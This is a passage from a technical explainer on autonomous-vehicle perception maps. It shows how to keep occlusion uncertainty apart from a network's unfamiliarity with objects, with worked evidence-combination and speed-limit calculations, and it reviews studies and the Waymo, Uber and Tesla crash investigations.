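| Rule | Free | Occupied | Unknown |
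|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Yager | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.52 |

With Yager's rule, the unknown mass at the edge of the hedge gradually rises towards the same high value as on the road behind the van. Software that has to distinguish conflict from missing evidence therefore needs the conflict K as a separate entry. Unlike with Dempster's rule, the result also depends on the order of the measurements.

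Dempster's rule and Yager's rule both assume that the two pieces of evidence being combined come from independent sources. Berlenko and Krinkin prove that under Dempster's rule every informative measurement lowers the unknown mass, whatever it indicates. Yager's rule can raise the unknown mass, but only if the evidence conflicts.

The choice between log-odds and Dempster's rule made little difference in Berlenko and Krinkin's main comparison. When single measurements had the same strength under both, log-odds did better by 0.001 to 0.022 on scales from 0 to 1. In a simulation with several robots, Dempster's rule produced obstacle edges 12 percent sharper than log-odds before this matching and 22 percent less sharp after it. On real data, the scores cover only the 13 to 14 percent of cells that test scans had observed, so they don't measure performance on hidden cells.

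### How ten guesses become certainty

On the quieter streets from the earlier example, a fifth of the parking bays behind vans hold a car. A network that has learned this outputs 0.2 for a hidden bay, which is correct and corresponds to odds of 0.25. If the car waits for one second and the software treats the ten frames as independent evidence, the odds starting from an even prior are

0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

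or about one in a million. Clamping at −10 stops the fall at one in 22,000, which is still wrong by a factor of more than 4,000.

Part of the error comes from the even prior. If the prior is 0.2 and the network also outputs 0.2 for the bay, the formula cancels each frame's contribution and the estimate stays at 0.2. But the network may output 0.3 for a bay on a slightly busier street. Each frame then raises the estimate, which reaches 0.98 after ten frames. A better prior therefore prevents this drift only in cells where the network's output equals the prior.

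Combining belief masses has the same problem. Suppose the network repeatedly guesses free 0.3 and unknown 0.7 for a hidden cell and, as in the previous example, the sensors observe nothing new about the cell. Applying Dempster's rule ten times reduces the unknown mass to 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028 and raises the belief in free to 0.972. Yager's rule gives the same numbers because the guesses never conflict.

Correia Marques, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping*, describe this effect for maps that give each voxel an object class. If a network assigns 51 percent to a class from each of 50 nearby viewpoints, the combined estimate is 88 percent. Using 100 indoor scans, they also tested whether calibrating the network on single images first helps. For one network, the calibration error per pixel fell from 0.124 to 0.114, but the error of the finished map fell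 only from 0.451 to 0.450.

Choosing the temperature to suit the finished map worked much better, cutting the map's error to 0.176. It also raised the error on single images to 0.546, because it made the network's predictions for each frame far too underconfident. The right temperature depends on how often the camera sees a voxel. Dividing the scores by ten compensates for adding up ten identical frames but not fifty, so the map could become overconfident again while the car waits at a long red light.

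Averaging the frames is simpler, and Correia Marques and colleagues found that it generally did well. It keeps the estimate for the hidden bay at 0.2 however long the car waits. But it also keeps confidence from growing when the sensor takes real measurements. Three echoes that each indicate a probability of 0.88 average to 0.88, while adding their log-odds gives 0.998. Confidence should therefore grow with repeated measurements but not with repeated guesses. Berlenko and Krinkin mention, but did not test, a rule by Denœux for evidence from overlapping sources, under which combining a guess with itself returns the same guess.

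### What changes when the vehicle moves

Waiting in place reduces neither occlusion uncertainty nor uncertainty from missing training data, but moving the car usually distinguishes them. If the car edges forward past a van, uncertainty about the area behind the van falls within a few frames. Moving forward helps less with a plaster dragon that is already in view but was missing from the training data. If the network gives the dragon a 10 percent chance of being an obstacle, it will probably output something similar in the next frame, because the same weights process nearly the same input. Multiplying the odds from ten such frames as if they were independent gives odds of 1 to 3.5 billion that the dragon is an obstacle, even though the last nine frames added almost no information.

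Running an ensemble of five networks over ten frames produces fifty outputs, but not fifty independent estimates. The networks' disagreement about an object missing from the training data, such as a dragon, is about the same in every frame. Software that treats the outputs as independent will therefore underestimate the uncertainty of their average.

In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car has stopped ahead, and the tracking software drops it after nine missed detections in a row. Five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed one frame in ten at random, the probability of fourteen misses in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴. But if one stopped vehicle in a thousand is of a type the network never recognises, the probability is at least one in a thousand.

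*The missing link* (2021), a template for safety arguments, bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence separately for each condition, such as rain or snow, because a shared condition changes how the errors in different frames are related. Simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) also suggest that the relation between errors in different frames affects safety. When the simulated vehicle followed another one, detecting that vehicle in more than about 75 percent of frames prevented no further collisions. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more.

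Some methods give unfamiliar inputs less weight in the map. *Robust Fusion for Bayesian Semantic Mapping* (2023) scales each prediction by the network's epistemic uncertainty and also corrects for repeated observations. This correction is essential because a weight of 0.1 on its own would only delay false certainty from ten frames to a hundred. The weighting also doesn't help if the networks agree on a wrong answer, as with the dragon's grey tail in the earlier example.

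Model ignorance can also change as the car approaches. The float may look like nothing in the training data from 60 metres, but the wheels of its trailer may be familiar from ten metres. Uncertainty that persists after the view has opened is still a useful sign of model ignorance, provided the measurements from different rays agree. Uncertainty also persists at the hedge, but the measurements there conflict.

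### Counting a network's guess once

In 2020, Bauer and colleagues built a map that limits the influence of a network's guesses. It combines the evidential radar network from their 2019 study with a geometric radar model. They observed the repeated-evidence problem when Dempster's rule accumulated the network's slight bias towards "occupied" in hidden areas until those areas looked occupied.

Their scheme handles each guess in three steps:

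1. It raises the unknown mass of the guess to a lower limit if it is below that limit, and shrinks the other two masses to match.
2. It multiplies the masses for free and occupied by a factor γ and adds the remainder to the unknown mass. The factor is γ = tanh(10 · max(0, u(map) − u(guess))), so a guess counts only if it is more certain than the map already is. A second bound on γ is meant to keep the combined unknown mass from falling below the limit.
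3. It combines the result with the map by Yager's rule.

One equation in the paper subtracts the unknown masses in the opposite order, which would accept only guesses that are less certain than the map. The final formula uses the order given here.

For the guess of free 0.3 and unknown 0.7, an empty map gives γ = tanh(3) ≈ 0.995 in the first frame, and the unknown mass falls to 0.701. The second frame lowers it to 0.698. After that γ is 0, so further copies of the guess change nothing. Plain accumulation would have lowered the unknown mass to 0.028.

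Geometric measurements are combined using Dempster's rule, which never raises a cell's unknown mass. If they push that mass below the limit, it stays there and the network can no longer change the cell. Yager's rule suits the network's guesses because it returns conflicting mass to "unknown", and a later guess can then move that mass to the right state.

Bauer and colleagues tested the scheme on nuScenes with cells about 8 centimetres wide. The reference was a map from ray casting with the roof lidar. The scores are IoU in percent:

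| Radar map | Free | Occupied | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, plain accumulation by Dempster's rule | 61.8 | 2.1 | 11.1 |
| Network, keeping the most certain guess | 69.6 | 3.4 | 46.0 |
| Network, limit and discounting | 71.6 | 4.8 | 46.2 |
| Geometric model alone | 76.7 | 6.0 | 63.6 |
| Both combined | 76.9 | 5.4 | 45.7 |

Simply adding up the guesses did badly, especially on unknown cells. Most of the improvement came from not adding them up, and discounting improved all three scores a little further. However, the combined map was hardly better than the geometric model on free cells and worse on the other two kinds.

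The low score for unknown cells is partly an intended result of the scheme. If the network correctly fills in road that the lidar could not see, the reference still labels the cell as unknown, so it counts as an error. The results do not show how many of these filled cells were right. The occupied scores are low for every map, perhaps because an outline that is off by two 8-centimetre cells hardly overlaps with the true one. Bauer and colleagues show the benefit of earlier coverage only in example maps and give no value for the limit, so an engineer has to find one by testing.

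The scheme protects against repetition but not against a first guess that is confident and wrong. Suppose the limit is 0.4 and the network mistakes the dragon for open road. The cell goes straight to free 0.6 and unknown 0.4. A later guess of "occupied" can't have an unknown mass below 0.4 either, so γ is 0 and the scheme ignores it. The error remains until a geometric measurement contradicts it. More generally, a later frame has no effect if the network is less sure in it than it was in an earlier one.

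Comparing a cell's unknown mass with the limit also doesn't reliably show whether its evidence came from measurements or from the network. The geometric radar model assigns a free mass of 0.3 to cells that a ray crosses. Two such measurements without any guess from the network leave an unknown mass of 0.49, which is still above the limit and could equally come from the network. A single ray also lowers the unknown mass of a network-filled cell from 0.4 to 0.28. The cell then counts as verified, although most of its belief in "free" came from the network's guess.

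Geometric measurements can also repeat the same evidence or the same error. The radar model uses the last ten scans, so if the map takes in a new image at every scan, the same echo enters up to ten times and Dempster's rule counts it each time. A lidar that misses a glass wall will miss it again from the same position. *Fusion of neural networks, for LIDAR-based evidential road mapping* treats hidden places more strictly, building its road map only from points the lidar measured, because gaps or small obstacles may lie between them. But a network labels those points as road or obstacle, so its errors on unfamiliar surfaces can still accumulate.

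### Separate records for one cell

The unknown mass in this scheme has to represent both how much evidence there is and where it came from. Storing the two separately is easier. A map can keep three records for each cell and update each with a different rule.

**Visibility** has two entries, whether the cell is in view now and how much time has passed since it was last in view. Ray casting recomputes the first in every frame, so nothing accumulates across frames. The second resets to zero whenever the cell is in view.

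The occupancy belief for a cell is the sum of two log-odds, one measured and one guessed by the network. Echoes and passing rays change the measured part only while the cell is in view. The evidence from any one vehicle position should be capped, because errors such as those caused by glass walls can repeat. Each new guess replaces the old one, so the guess acts as a prior that counts once. When the cell comes into view, the software freezes the last guess made before then, because later guesses use the same echoes that the measured part already counts.

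The software measures a cell's **familiarity** by averaging an ensemble's disagreement or a feature density over the last ten frames. Averaging over more frames smooths this value but does not make the scene more familiar. Keeping the worst value instead of the average would let false alarms accumulate. If each ordinary frame has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, 39 percent of ordinary cells will have at least one within 50 frames. The software restarts the average when the cell comes into view. If the cell is hidden again, the software keeps the value from the last visible frame.

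*GEM-Occ* (2026), a system that builds a lasting 3D map from camera images, uses a similar rule for occupancy. It adds evidence for free space along each ray only up to the surface, so it revises a cell when visible evidence contradicts it and keeps the stored state of hidden cells. But a network predicts where the surface is, and if it places the surface behind the dragon, the system will erase the dragon from the map. If the vehicle has a lidar, ending the ray at the lidar echo is safer.

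A stored state also becomes outdated, because a pedestrian can walk into a cell that was free three seconds ago. Suppose the measured log-odds halve every two seconds the cell is out of view, which moves the cell back towards the network's guess. The table shows one cell, at ten frames per second, in a hidden parking bay that turns out to contain a second carnival float. Each echo adds 2 to the measured log-odds. The last column gives the ensemble's mutual information in nats.

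| Frame | Situation | In view | Guess | Measured log-odds | Probability of occupied | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The van blocks the view | No | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 10 | The car is still waiting | No | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 20 | The car has edged forward, first echo | Yes | 0.20 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 22 | Third echo | Yes | 0.20 | 6 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| 42 | A bus has blocked the view for two seconds | No | 0.20 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.30 |

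In frame 10 the cell is hidden, probably free and of a familiar kind. By frame 22 it is visible and almost certainly occupied, so occlusion no longer causes uncertainty. The disagreement is now high because the network was not trained on floats. The echoes show that something is there, but not what it is or how it might move.

A map that added up the guesses would have reached the lower clamp of −10 by frame 8. Three echoes would then raise the value only to −4, which still gives the float a probability of 1.8 percent. False certainty about a hidden cell can therefore persist after the first real measurements arrive.

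Halving the evidence for free and occupied space at the same rate is a simplification. Evidence for free space should fade faster near a pavement, where someone can step out, and evidence for a wall need hardly fade at all. The extra storage is small, since five four-byte numbers per cell take up 3.6 megabytes on a grid of 180,000 cells, the size that van Kempen and colleagues use.

### Views from other vehicles and the roadside

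A sensor that can already see behind the van, such as one on a lamp post opposite, can reduce occlusion uncertainty as well as moving the car can. Hyper-V2X shares camera data between vehicles, and *Multi-Agent Cooperative Camera-Based Evidential Occupancy Grid Generation* combines the views from roadside infrastructure and the vehicle. *Collaborative Grid Mapping for Moving Object Tracking Evaluation* provides real recordings from three vehicles and a roadside sensor for testing this approach, but they cover only three short scenarios with about a dozen road users, which is too few to measure rare errors.

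If every car of one make runs the same network, they all share its model ignorance, and ten of them may mistake the dragon float for open road. Their agreement is no more independent than agreement among ten frames from one car, although their different viewpoints help somewhat, since the float may look more familiar from behind. A network trained on different data offers better evidence, and a geometric lidar rule can confirm that something solid is there, but neither reduces the first network's model ignorance.

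When cars share maps, a car can also receive its own evidence back and count it twice. Suppose car A guesses that a cell is free with mass 0.3, leaving 0.7 unknown, and transmits this guess to car B, which has no view of the cell but stores the guess and sends it back. If A combines this with its own map by Dempster's rule, its unknown mass falls from 0.7 to 0.49, although it has received only its own guess. Ben Ayed, Dachraoui and colleagues (2025), in *Overview on evidential fusion approaches in the context of collaborative perception*, review combination methods for reliable and unreliable sources, but even a perfectly reliable partner would cause this error. Keeping measurements and guesses in separate records makes the error easier to avoid, because each car can then transmit only the measured part for cells it has seen itself, with the sender and the time of measurement.

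The sender's position and heading must also be accurate. A heading error of one degree shifts a point 40 metres away by 70 centimetres, which is more than four 16-centimetre cells. If the message is 0.2 seconds old, a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second has moved a metre since the measurement. The receiving car should spread the evidence over neighbouring cells and weaken it with age. Otherwise, it may mark the cyclist's actual position as free.

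## Choosing the vehicle's response to each kind of unknown

If the map records visibility, occupancy and familiarity separately, the planner (the software that chooses the car's path and speed) can respond differently to each kind of unknown. On the street with the van and the dragon, suitable responses are:

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | The near side of the van. Pass it with normal clearance. | The dragon. Distrust the network's label and any output of "free", rely on measured distances, keep more distance or stop safely, and save the recording for training. |
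| Hidden | The road behind the van. Limit speed, assume that someone may be there, and move to gain a view. | The road behind the dragon. Limit speed for the worst case, because the network's estimate of who might be there has no basis. Look for a view without going close to the dragon. |

### A speed limit for hidden space

Suppose the street bends around the van, so the car can see only the next 12 metres of its lane. Something may be standing just beyond that point, so the car has to be able to stop within 12 metres. At speed v it covers v·t during a reaction time t and v²/(2a) while braking at a rate a. If d is the distance to the edge of view, the highest safe speed satisfies

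v·t + v²/(2a) = d, so v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2ad)

With d = 12 metres, t = 0.5 seconds and a = 6 m/s², v = −3 + √153 ≈ 9.4 metres per second, or 34 kilometres per hour. The car covers 4.7 metres before the brakes act and 7.3 metres while braking.

This limit assumes the hidden road user stands still. If a cyclist comes round the bend towards the car at 5 metres per second and doesn't brake, the limit drops to 5.3 metres per second, because the cyclist covers part of the 12 metres.

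On a straight street, the danger is a person stepping out from behind the van at the side of the lane. The person comes into view on passing the van's outer side and then needs a time T to cross the gap to the car's path. If the car is far enough away at that moment, it can stop. If it is closer, its front has to be past the crossing point before the person gets there. One of the two is always possible if the stopping distance is no longer than v·T, which gives

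v ≤ 2a(T − t)

| Gap between the van and the car's path | Person walking at 2 m/s | Child running at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 3 m/s | No safe speed |
| 2 m | 6 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 3 m | 12 m/s | 6 m/s |

Widening the gap to the van from 2 metres to 3 doubles the limit for the walking person and triples it for the running child. Even then, the person could walk into the side of the car.

### Planning for road users nobody has seen

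Set-based prediction extends this reasoning to any street layout. Instead of guessing one path for a hidden road user, the planner computes every place that a road user could reach:

1. It takes all the hidden cells that could contain a pedestrian, cyclist or car.
2. It assumes that one is there, moving at any speed up to a chosen maximum.
3. For each moment in the next few seconds, it marks everything within reach. For a pedestrian with a maximum speed of 2 metres per second, this is everything within 2 metres of the hidden cells after one second and within 4 metres after two, except where a wall is in the way.
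4. It accepts a plan only if the plan ends in a full stop and the car stays out of the marked area until then.

The planner repeats this several times a second. If it finds no acceptable new plan, the car carries out the stop at the end of the last accepted plan. Once the car can see that the strip behind the van is empty, the marked area shrinks and the car can speed up.

The guarantee holds only if hidden road users move no faster than the assumed maximum speeds. Allowing for a running child behind every van means the car can't pass at all where the gap is 1.5 metres, but if the planner allows only for walking adults, the guarantee doesn't cover the child. Engineers have to choose these assumptions for each kind of place, for example by excluding pedestrians on motorways and including running children near schools.

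A planner could also use the probability that someone is in a hidden area. If a pedestrian stands behind 2 percent of parked vans, a car that passes 50 vans passes one hidden pedestrian on average, and most hidden pedestrians will stay where they are. Weighing this risk against the delay from slowing down allows higher speeds than planning for the worst case, but it requires well-calibrated probabilities for hidden cells. Behind an object missing from the training data, there is no reason to trust the probability, so the worst case is the better basis.

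Moving for a better view works best if the car moves sideways early. A roof sensor one metre to the side of the van and 12 metres before its far end can see only 8 centimetres into the space behind the van, measured one metre beyond that end. At 3 metres before the far end it can see 33 centimetres, but by then the car's front bumper is almost level with the end of the van. Doubling the sideways distance doubles both figures, and the car can do this while it still has room to stop.

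### Why the speed limit does not help with the dragon

The formula for the 12-metre limit uses the distance to the nearest hidden cell. The dragon is in full view, so if the network marks the dragon's cells as free, the planner treats them as empty road. If the nearest hidden cell is 40 metres away, the formula allows the vehicle to drive towards the dragon at 19 metres per second, or 69 kilometres per hour.

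If the dragon never appears on the map, the car will not brake for it, so driving more slowly is not enough. A late correction helps little. If the network first marks the dragon's space as occupied at a distance of 8 metres, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers 6.9 of those metres before it starts braking, then hits the dragon at about 48 kilometres per hour.

A lidar can measure the distance to the plaster without any training data. The planner should therefore use the distance to the nearest hidden cell or to the first solid echo above the road, whichever is shorter, and should not let a network output of "free" override the echo. The car may then brake for stray echoes, such as those from raindrops. Requiring echoes in three further frames would remove many of these false obstacles, but at ten frames per second it would delay braking by 0.3 seconds, or about 4 metres of travel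 at 50 kilometres per hour. A car with only cameras lacks this safeguard if a network also estimates its distances.

The planner also has to predict how the dragon might move, and this prediction usually depends on the label. If the network labels the float as a building, the planner expects it to stay put. Without a reliable label, the planner can assume that the float may move in any direction at up to, say, 2 metres per second. While the car reacts and brakes to a stop from speed v, the float can travel

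clearance = 2 · (t + v/a)

The required clearance is 4.3 metres for a car passing at 10 metres per second and 2.7 metres at 5 metres per second. If the street is too narrow for this, the car should stop where it won't block a junction or railway crossing and ask for help from a remote operator, who can recognise a carnival float immediately.

The car should save for later training the raw sensor data from before and after the encounter, together with the visibility map and the familiarity score.

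Other drivers' behavior can also be evidence of an object that the network misses. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in the CARLA simulator. Its logical rules infer an obstacle when several nearby cars change lanes at the same place and no junction explains it. In one experiment, the obstacles were animals missing from the training data, and the rules ran only when an evidential network's epistemic uncertainty exceeded a fixed threshold.

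The network alone detected none of the animals. With the rules, the system detected 29 percent of them in one simulated town and 33 percent in another, without false alarms. Kimbrell and colleagues attribute the misses to the uncertainty estimate, which did not trigger the rules for every animal. Without the rules, the network was still 93 and 94 percent accurate in the two towns because few frames contained an animal, so accuracy is a poor measure for rare objects. The method also needs other traffic, so it would not help the first car to reach an animal on an empty street.

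The same system uses what the paper calls aleatoric uncertainty to trigger a different check, which infers a traffic light's state from the movement of other cars. Across four towns, the system detected 77 to 99 percent of red lights with this check, up from 42 to 79 percent without it. Using a different check for each kind of uncertainty is sensible, but the researchers tested this one by adding artificial noise to the traffic-light detector, not with occlusion. Their aleatoric score also depends only on the highest class probability, which can be low for an unfamiliar input too.

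### The cost of confusing the two

If the ignorance score also rises in hidden cells, ordinary parked vans set off the alarm for unfamiliar objects. Suppose the score averages 0 in familiar visible cells, 3 in familiar hidden cells and 4 on visible unfamiliar objects, and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. One threshold for all cells then gives these alarm rates:

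| Threshold | Familiar, visible | Familiar, hidden | Unfamiliar, visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.1% | 46% | 82% |
| 6.1 | Almost 0 | 0.1% | 2% |

At a threshold of 3.1, nearly half of the familiar hidden cells raise an alarm, so the car would brake or call an operator on every street with parked vans. Raising the threshold to 6.1 stops the false alarms, but the system misses 98 percent of the unfamiliar objects. With the visibility map, the engineer can use 3.1 for visible cells and 6.1 for hidden ones, and the system still detects 82 percent of visible unfamiliar objects.

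The opposite mistake is to treat the dragon as a hidden area. The planner then edges the car forward for a better view, but the uncertainty persists, so the car edges forward again. A car that starts 6 metres away and creeps at half a metre per second reaches the dragon after 12 seconds.

Ray casting can prevent this. Before the vehicle moves, the planner can compute which uncertain cells on the route would become visible from the new position. The move would reveal many cells on the road behind the van but none on the dragon's near side, so the planner should keep the vehicle away from the dragon and use the response for unfamiliar objects.

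### Does a driving agent benefit from knowing what is uncertain?

Even a perfect warning helps only if the driving software responds well to it. Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, tested this with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. In the CARLA simulator, the agent had to drive 150 metres straight ahead as fast as possible behind two cars that kept braking. It could accelerate or brake but not steer, and it received an overhead map of the road.

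The researchers made the map unreliable by deleting the nearest car in front, both cars in front, the car behind, or all three. They trained three agents for two million time steps each. The first learned with correct maps, and the second learned with a changing mixture of deletions and no warning. The third learned with the same mixture but also received a signal showing which vehicles were missing.

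The agent trained on correct maps always hit the car in front when the researchers deleted that car from the map. The agent without a warning learned to drive defensively. With all other vehicles deleted, it braked in 95 percent of its actions, although the map showed an empty road. In 60 trials with the mixture of deletions, the two agents trained on unreliable maps compared as follows:

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
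|---|---|---|
| Trials finished | 58% | 33% |
| Actions that were braking | 70% | 57% |
| Average distance to the car in front | 38 m | 29 m |
| Average distance travelled | 133 m | 116 m |
| Average time steps per trial | 3,818 | 2,516 |

According to the abstract, the informed agent generally finishes faster while accounting for risks. Its average speed was about a third higher, and in a sample trial it followed more closely when the signal showed that the map in front was correct. But it finished 20 of the 60 trials, while the uninformed agent finished 35. These counts appear only in the appendix. The informed agent's trials were also shorter partly because a collision ends a trial early. Even with the correct map, its completion rate was 10 percentage points lower than the uninformed agent's.

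The reward may explain part of this. In the formula as printed, a collision subtracts 50 points and each metre driven adds 3 to 5. The penalty therefore cancels the reward for only 10 to 17 metres of driving, although a collision also forfeits the rewards for the rest of the route. An agent trained with this reward may use better information mainly to drive faster. Grabowsky and colleagues also tested only one selected policy for each kind of training, so another training run could give a different result.

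Deleting a car from the map is more like mapping the dragon as free space than like hiding the strip behind the van, because the missing car's cells look like visible, empty road. The warning identified the missing cars exactly, which no familiarity score can do. The study therefore does not show whether separate signals for hidden and unfamiliar cells would help. A test of that would have to give the agent both signals, on routes where it sometimes helps to move for a better view and sometimes helps to keep away.

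### A child between waiting cars in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, moved to its front and crossed quickly behind the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25-mph zone, about 12 metres past the end of a 15-mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries.

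According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. The company's model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. This comparison covers only the reaction once she was in view, not whether a careful driver would have approached the queue more slowly.

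That earlier decision is the main concern of NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the investigation, the agency asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. It describes the vehicle that hid the child as a double-parked SUV, but the later NTSB account, which draws on video, places that vehicle in the queue.

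Approach speed matters because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At a constant braking rate, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes a distance proportional to 15² = 225. If the car had been traveling at 15 mph when the child appeared at the same distance, and had reacted and braked in the same way, it would have stopped before reaching her. This calculation does not account for the child being at a different point in her crossing.

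With the reaction time and braking rate used above, 7.6 metres per second is a safe speed only if the child is in view for at least 1.1 seconds before she reaches the car's path. If she runs at 3 metres per second, that requires a gap of 3.4 metres. Neither agency reports the actual gap or the distance at which she came into view.

The girl was hidden at first, and children near a school are familiar, so the suitable response was the one for the road behind the van. The published accounts do not show whether the car's map marked the space between the queuing vehicles as hidden, what probability it assigned to a person being there, or whether the car was driving below the speed limit for that reason. As of March 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

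### A detected pedestrian in Tempe

The fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows that detecting an object early is not enough to prevent a collision. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* describes a modified Volvo test vehicle that hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road on the evening of 18 March 2018. According to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but did not identify the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

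The formula v ≤ 2a(T − t) also gives the highest speed from which a car can stop with a warning time of T. This speed is 61 metres per second for a warning time of 5.6 seconds, far above any speed limit, but only 8.4 metres per second, or 30 kilometres per hour, for 1.2 seconds.

In between, the system switched her label several times between vehicle, bicycle and other, and failed to predict that her path would cross the lane (Fortune, 2019). The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was watching a video. Uber later told the investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

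An occlusion response would not have helped once the sensors had detected her. The response for unfamiliar objects would have suited the situation better, because it relies on measured positions when the label is unreliable and assumes that the object may enter the lane. But the changing labels don't prove that the training data lacked people pushing bicycles. The network could have been trained on many of them and still have confused the labels at night. A familiarity score recorded at the time could have helped to distinguish these explanations. Neither uncertainty estimate would have revealed that the system was designed without an allowance for people outside crosswalks.

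### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Glare can hide part of the road from a camera and also produce images unlike those in the training data. It is a central issue in the US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver assistance system that a driver must supervise. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that officials reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

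Tesla has updated the software that detects a degraded camera view, and concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. The news site Electrek (2026) describes this as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

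Even at a speed that suits the view, a warning that comes only when an obstacle appears is of little use. If fog reduces the cameras' range to 40 metres, the stopping formula allows 19 metres per second. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to take over covers 48 metres in that time, which is more than the visible road. The system therefore has to detect that its view is poor, then slow the car and warn the driver when the range shrinks. If it marks the fogged part of the road as visible and free, the distance used in the formula is too long, as with the dragon.

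The public documents do not show which of these failures occurred. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, officials ask how the system identifies an obscured view, for example by confidence scores or sensor monitoring, and which conditions it cannot recognise. They also request all material about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which they consider relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including the one about that document, but kept the 12 August deadline for the question about recognising an obscured view.

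A low confidence score can result from either missing measurements or unfamiliar images, so investigators could not identify the cause from scores alone. They would also need to know which parts of the road were still visible in each frame, and how common similar glare, fog and dust were in the training data. They could then run the recordings through a network trained on more images of these conditions. If that network still could not detect the vehicle ahead, adding another sensor or lowering the speed would be more likely to help.
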